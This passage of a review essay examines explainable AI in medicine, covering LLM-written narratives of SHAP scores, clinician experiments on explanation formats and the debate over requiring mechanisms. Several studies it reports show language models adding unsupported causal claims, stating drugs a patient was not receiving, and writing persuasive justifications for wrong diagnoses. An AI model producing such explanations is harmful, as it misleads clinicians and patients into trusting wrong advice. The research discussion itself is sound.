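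Other studies support using pathways, but most of them change other things along with the biology. *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* found that the two best methods, DeePathNet and DeepKEGG, both use pathways, while P-NET, which also uses them, did poorly. But DeepKEGG is one of the three models that did better with random connections, so the pathways probably don't explain its success. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* reports that PINNet beat ordinary networks, and that another model's predictions got worse when its developers removed the biological restrictions on its connections. Removing the restrictions also adds connections, so neither result separates the effect of biology from the effect of having fewer weights.

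### Turning scores into prose

Many recent systems give SHAP scores to a language model and ask it to write an explanation. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program ranks the inputs by the size of their scores and puts the top ones into a prompt with some background. The paper distinguishes a description, which only restates the scores, from a narrative, which includes cause-and-effect relationships between the inputs and the model's decision. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue for narratives because a list of scores shows what influenced a prediction but not why the prediction occurred.

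They are right about the list, but turning it into a story does not supply the missing reason. If the prompt contains only scores, the language model has to draw on its general knowledge for anything further or invent it. The table shows sentences that might appear in a narrative about the patient with both signs. Relative to a patient with neither, this patient's scores are 0.35 for fever and 0.20 for fast heart rate.

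| Sentence | Do the scores support it? |
|---|---|
| Fever contributed more to the estimate than heart rate did. | Yes |
| Without the fever, the estimate would be 35 percentage points lower. | No, it would be 45 points lower |
| The estimate is so high because the two signs count for more together. | No, though it is true of the model |
| An infection has raised the patient's temperature. | No, though it may well be true |
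| Bringing down the fever would make an infection less likely. | No, and it is false |

A doctor reading all five sentences in one paragraph could not tell from the wording which ones came from the scores.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that language models may add unsupported claims and confuse attribution with causal inference. Researchers have warned about these errors more than they have measured them. Evaluations commonly check whether a narrative gives the right inputs, values and directions. A narrative can pass all these checks and still make a false causal claim, such as "the temperature of 38.9 °C raised the risk, so lowering it will help."

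Other common measures are no better at detecting the problem. Cedro and Martens found that standard text metrics, which use word frequencies or probabilities, can give equal or higher scores to circular text that explains nothing. Language models are often used as judges instead, but *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research showing that they agree with people about broad qualities and are weaker at checking numbers.

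In tests of NEURON, the language model added outside information despite explicit rules against it and five sources of evidence. A smaller language model sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed that the patient was receiving neither. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reduced such errors by using a larger model and by having ordinary code write part of the text about scores and values. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) reviews another approach, which divides the work among several language models so that one can write and another can check.

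These measures should help with wrong facts, and current language models are much stronger than the ones NEURON used. But a more capable model may still add causes if prompted for a causal story. A more direct remedy would be to label each causal sentence as a claim about the model or about the patient. Claims about the model would need a test, such as rerunning the model without the fever, and claims about the patient would need an entry in the knowledge base. Counting the sentences with neither would give the missing error rate.

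Developers could also reverse the sign of a score before giving it to the language model. If the fever score becomes −0.35, the language model should note in its narrative that this is surprising. If it instead explains fluently how fever protects against infection, that would show that it will justify whatever score it receives.

### A true mechanism on the wrong model

An explanation can be unfaithful even if every medical statement in it has been checked against a good knowledge base. For example, the pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. A language model asked to explain the negative score might write that many people with asthma use inhaled steroids, which reduce inflammation in the airways. That is true, and a knowledge base would confirm it. But the lower risk probably came from the intensive care these patients received, and a believable mechanism could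 have kept people from looking for that cause.

Any system that looks up knowledge by the name of an input has this weakness. It retrieves the same facts for the same patient and scores, however the model produced those scores. Building the knowledge into the network does not remove the problem. P-NET produced a reproducible ranking of real pathways even on shuffled outcomes, and a biologist or a language model could have written an accurate paragraph about each pathway.

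Swapping a network's internal states can show whether it follows a proposed mechanism, but that takes a lot of work. An easier check is to train a second copy of the model on shuffled outcomes and run the whole explanation system on it. If the explanations are as convincing as those for the original model, they do not depend on anything the original model learned.

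## Do people decide better when they are given the mechanism?

A doctor who knows how an infection speeds up the heart should judge a model's advice better than one who sees only attribution scores. Few experiments have tested this. Most experiments compare a prediction alone with one that comes with a chart, a marked image or a paragraph of text, and the text usually names signs of a disease without explaining how the disease produces them.

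### Advice about transfusions

The most direct comparison is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), in which 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood transfusions for surgery, before and after seeing a program's advice on each case. Each clinician used all three formats of the advice: the result only, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation.

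The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the whole distance:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first answer}-\text{final answer}}{\text{first answer}-\text{advice}}$$

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of infection at 0.30, sees the model's estimate of 0.60, and settles on 0.45. The doctor has moved 0.15 of the 0.30 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the doctor had ignored the model and 1 if the doctor had adopted its estimate.

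| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (doctors in specialist training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Fellows (doctors in further training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
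| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Senior doctors moved about a third of the way towards the advice when they saw only the result, and almost three-quarters of the way when they also saw the scores and the interpretation. In surgical departments, the format made no significant difference to how far clinicians moved. Those clinicians were still much more satisfied with the fullest explanation than with the result alone (an average score of 31.0 compared with 18.0), and their trust was significantly higher.

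The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. A clinician who moves 73% of the way towards wrong advice may make a worse decision than one who ignores it. The abstract and supplementary tables do not separate the results for right and wrong advice, so the higher acceptance is not evidence of better treatment.

The clinical interpretation also added several things, including medical content and more text. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students trusted one attribution method, Occlusion-1, more than another, SHAP. When the analysis accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 presented as text and SHAP presented as a chart. Clinicians may therefore have responded partly to the text itself. Clinical language can also leave out the mechanism, for example by calling a patient's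 haemoglobin low without explaining what further blood loss would do to the organs.

### When the advice is wrong

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, reported the effects of right and wrong AI advice separately. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide from photographs which moles were melanomas. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can interpret images.

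The table shows how much each kind of advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the plain prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. The AI was usually right, so people with the written explanation still gained about 3 points more overall, though the formats did not differ significantly in final accuracy. If these effects stayed the same, a written explanation would be worse than a plain prediction for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

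The explanations listed visible signs, such as an uneven border or several colours, but did not describe how a melanoma produces them. GPT-4V wrote each explanation to support the AI's prediction, whether or not it was correct. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A reader without medical training could see some asymmetry in the mole and conclude that the diagnosis was correct.

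Such after-the-fact explanations give a false impression of understanding, which Boris Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. In a clinic, this false impression makes more work for the doctor. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's wrong diagnosis, so the doctor has to talk them out of it as well as find the right one.

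Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The plain prediction raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy in any format. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas other people use the same explanation to form an opinion.

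Expertise may have limited the damage from wrong advice, but a simpler reason is that the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. The protection also seems to depend on when people see the advice. When physicians saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points.

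### Reasons in specialist terms

Written explanations did better in an experiment with radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave each of 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. A control group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

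Most of the steps in the published example connect findings to a diagnosis, but some include a little mechanism. The patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and many masses in the liver. GPT-4 correctly reasoned that long-standing blindness suggested a disease that began in the eye, such as melanoma, which can spread to other organs. But its list of five possible diagnoses for the same patient did not include melanoma.

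Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% for the brief format and 65% for the first item on the list. Among cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the researchers found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning, but a separate analysis that adjusted for the accuracy of the advice still favoured it.

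Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists detect errors. The table gives the percentage of cases in which radiologists followed the advice.

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 90.1 | 81.2 | 30.6 |
| List of five | 87.7 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8 | 94.0 | 30.4 |

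These figures give the suggestion little support. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the brief format. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was right, which would be unexpected if they were checking the steps. But GPT-4 made only four wrong step-by-step diagnoses, so a few unusual cases could have changed the percentages. The clearest result is that radiologists often accepted wrong diagnoses from the list. Spitzer and colleagues think that a list of five can look complete and discourage doctors from considering anything else.

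Dermatologists also became slightly more accurate when an AI explained its diagnoses in terms they use themselves. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained an AI to name the established skin characteristics behind its diagnosis and mark where they appeared. The 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, a gain of less than half an image out of the 16 that each of them judged. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

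The explanations named and located findings but did not cover how a melanoma causes them. Every dermatologist saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and later with the explanation, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, because research on radiologists suggests that doctors remember medical images poorly.

### More trust, same decisions

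In a study of intensive-care triage, a meaningless explanation seems to have increased doctors' trust. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, asked 32 doctors in Vienna to read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimate each patient's chance of survival. The doctors then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They believed two AI systems were giving advice, but both showed the same prepared figures, except that one also showed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most.

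The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, which is not a significant difference (*p* = 0.115). But the doctors later rated their trust in the system at a median of 4 out of 10 without the chart and 7 with it. The chart only marked inputs, some of which were fictional, and all the values were random numbers.

The doctors may have been right to give the chart no weight, and some of them questioned the factors in it. They also had only four hours for 59 patients, which left little time to study a chart. The experiment can't show whether a true explanation would have helped, but it shows that trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation is good.

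In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) propose a more useful measure, appropriate reliance, which means relying on the model when its estimate is better than one's own and not relying on it when it is worse. Over-reliance is relying on the model when its estimate is worse. They tested ten clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier scans reduced the error to 14.3 days, but this improvement was not significant, and some clinicians got worse. Appropriate reliance hardly changed, at 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, although the clinicians became more confident.

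One study came closer to giving doctors causes. Kyrimi and colleagues (2020) used a Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities along the arrows of a graph, to predict which patients would develop a blood-clotting disorder. It explained its predictions at three levels of detail. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians generally trusted the predictions, but that the explanations did not change their level of trust. The clinicians found the most detailed explanations too complex.

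Clinicians often like explanations that confirm what they already think. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff approved of SHAP because its scores matched their experience. One said they would have guessed the top-ranked input, a blood marker of heart strain. This agreement may be reassuring, but a model can rank the expected input first and still be wrong about the patient.

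None of these experiments compared a true mechanism with other text of the same length and style. To find out whether mechanisms improve decisions, researchers would have to give some doctors a list of findings, some a true mechanism and some a false one. They would also have to include enough wrong advice to see who rejects it. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that text makes advice more persuasive and that doctors sometimes decide slightly better with it.

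### The case against requiring mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often does well without knowing how its treatments work, as with aspirin and lithium. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors also weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and medicines in ways they can't fully explain, so a rule that bars unexplained predictions would hold software to a standard that doctors don't meet.

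London's stronger point is that treatments based on convincing mechanisms have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed taking out more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. London therefore puts careful testing ahead of explanation, and calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

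*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) objects to current explanation methods because they can fail for individual patients. It instead recommends rigorous internal validation, which tests a model on held-back patients from the same source, and external validation, which tests it on patients from elsewhere. It also cautions against requiring explanations from models in clinical use. The triage study supports this concern, since doctors recalled more trust in the system that displayed the random chart.

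Both arguments have good replies, though these don't justify demanding a mechanism in every case. One reply is that validation can miss a problem that affects few patients or that appears only when the model changes how doctors behave. The pneumonia model's asthma rule would pass validation wherever patients with asthma still went to intensive care. Someone who knows what asthma does to the lungs has a reason to question the rule before doctors use it to send anyone home.

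Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, included this kind of failure in an experiment. They gave 23 health professionals ten invented cases of patients with both cancer and COVID-19, along with a model's recommendation to admit or discharge each patient. The recommendations were based only on the severity of the COVID-19. In two cases, the model wrongly recommended discharge for a patient with a cancer emergency. One of these patients, Daniel, had started chemotherapy three days earlier, and his kidneys were failing because dying tumour cells were releasing their contents into his blood.

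SHAP scores cover only the model's inputs, so they can't show that the model ignores this process. A doctor who knows the mechanism would admit Daniel whatever the model recommended. Across the whole experiment, adding SHAP scores did not significantly change the professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding of the model.

London could answer that doctors' beliefs about mechanisms are often false, as they were for breast cancer. But a false belief does much less damage when it only prompts a test than when it justifies a treatment. If a doctor suspects that beta blockers make an infection model less accurate, the hospital can check the model's accuracy for patients who take them. If the suspicion is wrong, the hospital has lost a little time. Such suspicions also improve validation, because nobody can test every subgroup and they help the hospital choose which ones to check.

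Even an accurate prediction doesn't tell a doctor what to change. For that, the doctor needs to know the effect of an intervention, which a randomised trial can measure even when the mechanism is unknown. London gives the example of beta-carotene, a pigment in carrots. People who ate more foods rich in it tended to have less lung cancer, so an accurate model might well have given high beta-carotene a score that lowered the predicted risk. There was also a plausible mechanism, in which beta-carotene protected cells from damage. But in a trial, people at high risk who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died. Only the trial revealed that the association and the supposed mechanism both pointed the wrong way.

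This shows that a good trial should prevail over a theory it contradicts, but it does not refute the Russo–Williamson thesis that causal claims in medicine usually need both kinds of evidence.

Some philosophers also argue that a less accurate model could lead to better treatment if doctors understood it well enough to use it properly. In the experiments, doctors did lose some of the model's accuracy. In the ultrasound study, the model's average error was 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for clinicians who had its estimates and explanations. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. But the explanations in these studies recovered at most part of the lost accuracy, so choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would be risky.

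### Which decisions need a mechanism?

How much a doctor needs to know about a mechanism depends on the decision.

| Decision | What the doctor or hospital needs to know | Is a mechanism necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Which scans to read first | Whether the model ranks similar patients accurately | No |
| Whether to test a feverish patient's blood for bacteria | The patient's chance of infection | Usually not |
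| Whether to give a drug that trials have tested on similar patients | The drug's benefits and harms in those trials | No |
| Whether to give it to someone the trials excluded | Whether its effects will be the same in this patient | Yes, along with any direct evidence |
| Whether to believe a low risk estimate for a patient on a beta blocker | Whether the usual link between infection and heart rate still holds | Yes |
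| Which groups of patients to check before using a model in a new hospital | Where drugs, illnesses or local care could break the patterns it learned | Yes, including how the hospital produces its records |

Even when a mechanism matters, the doctor may need very little of it. For the patient with a heart rate of 92, a doctor who knows what beta blockers do needs only a reminder that the patient takes one. Describing the steps from prostaglandin E2 to the blood vessels in the skin would make the explanation longer, and perhaps more persuasive, but wouldn't help the doctor decide.
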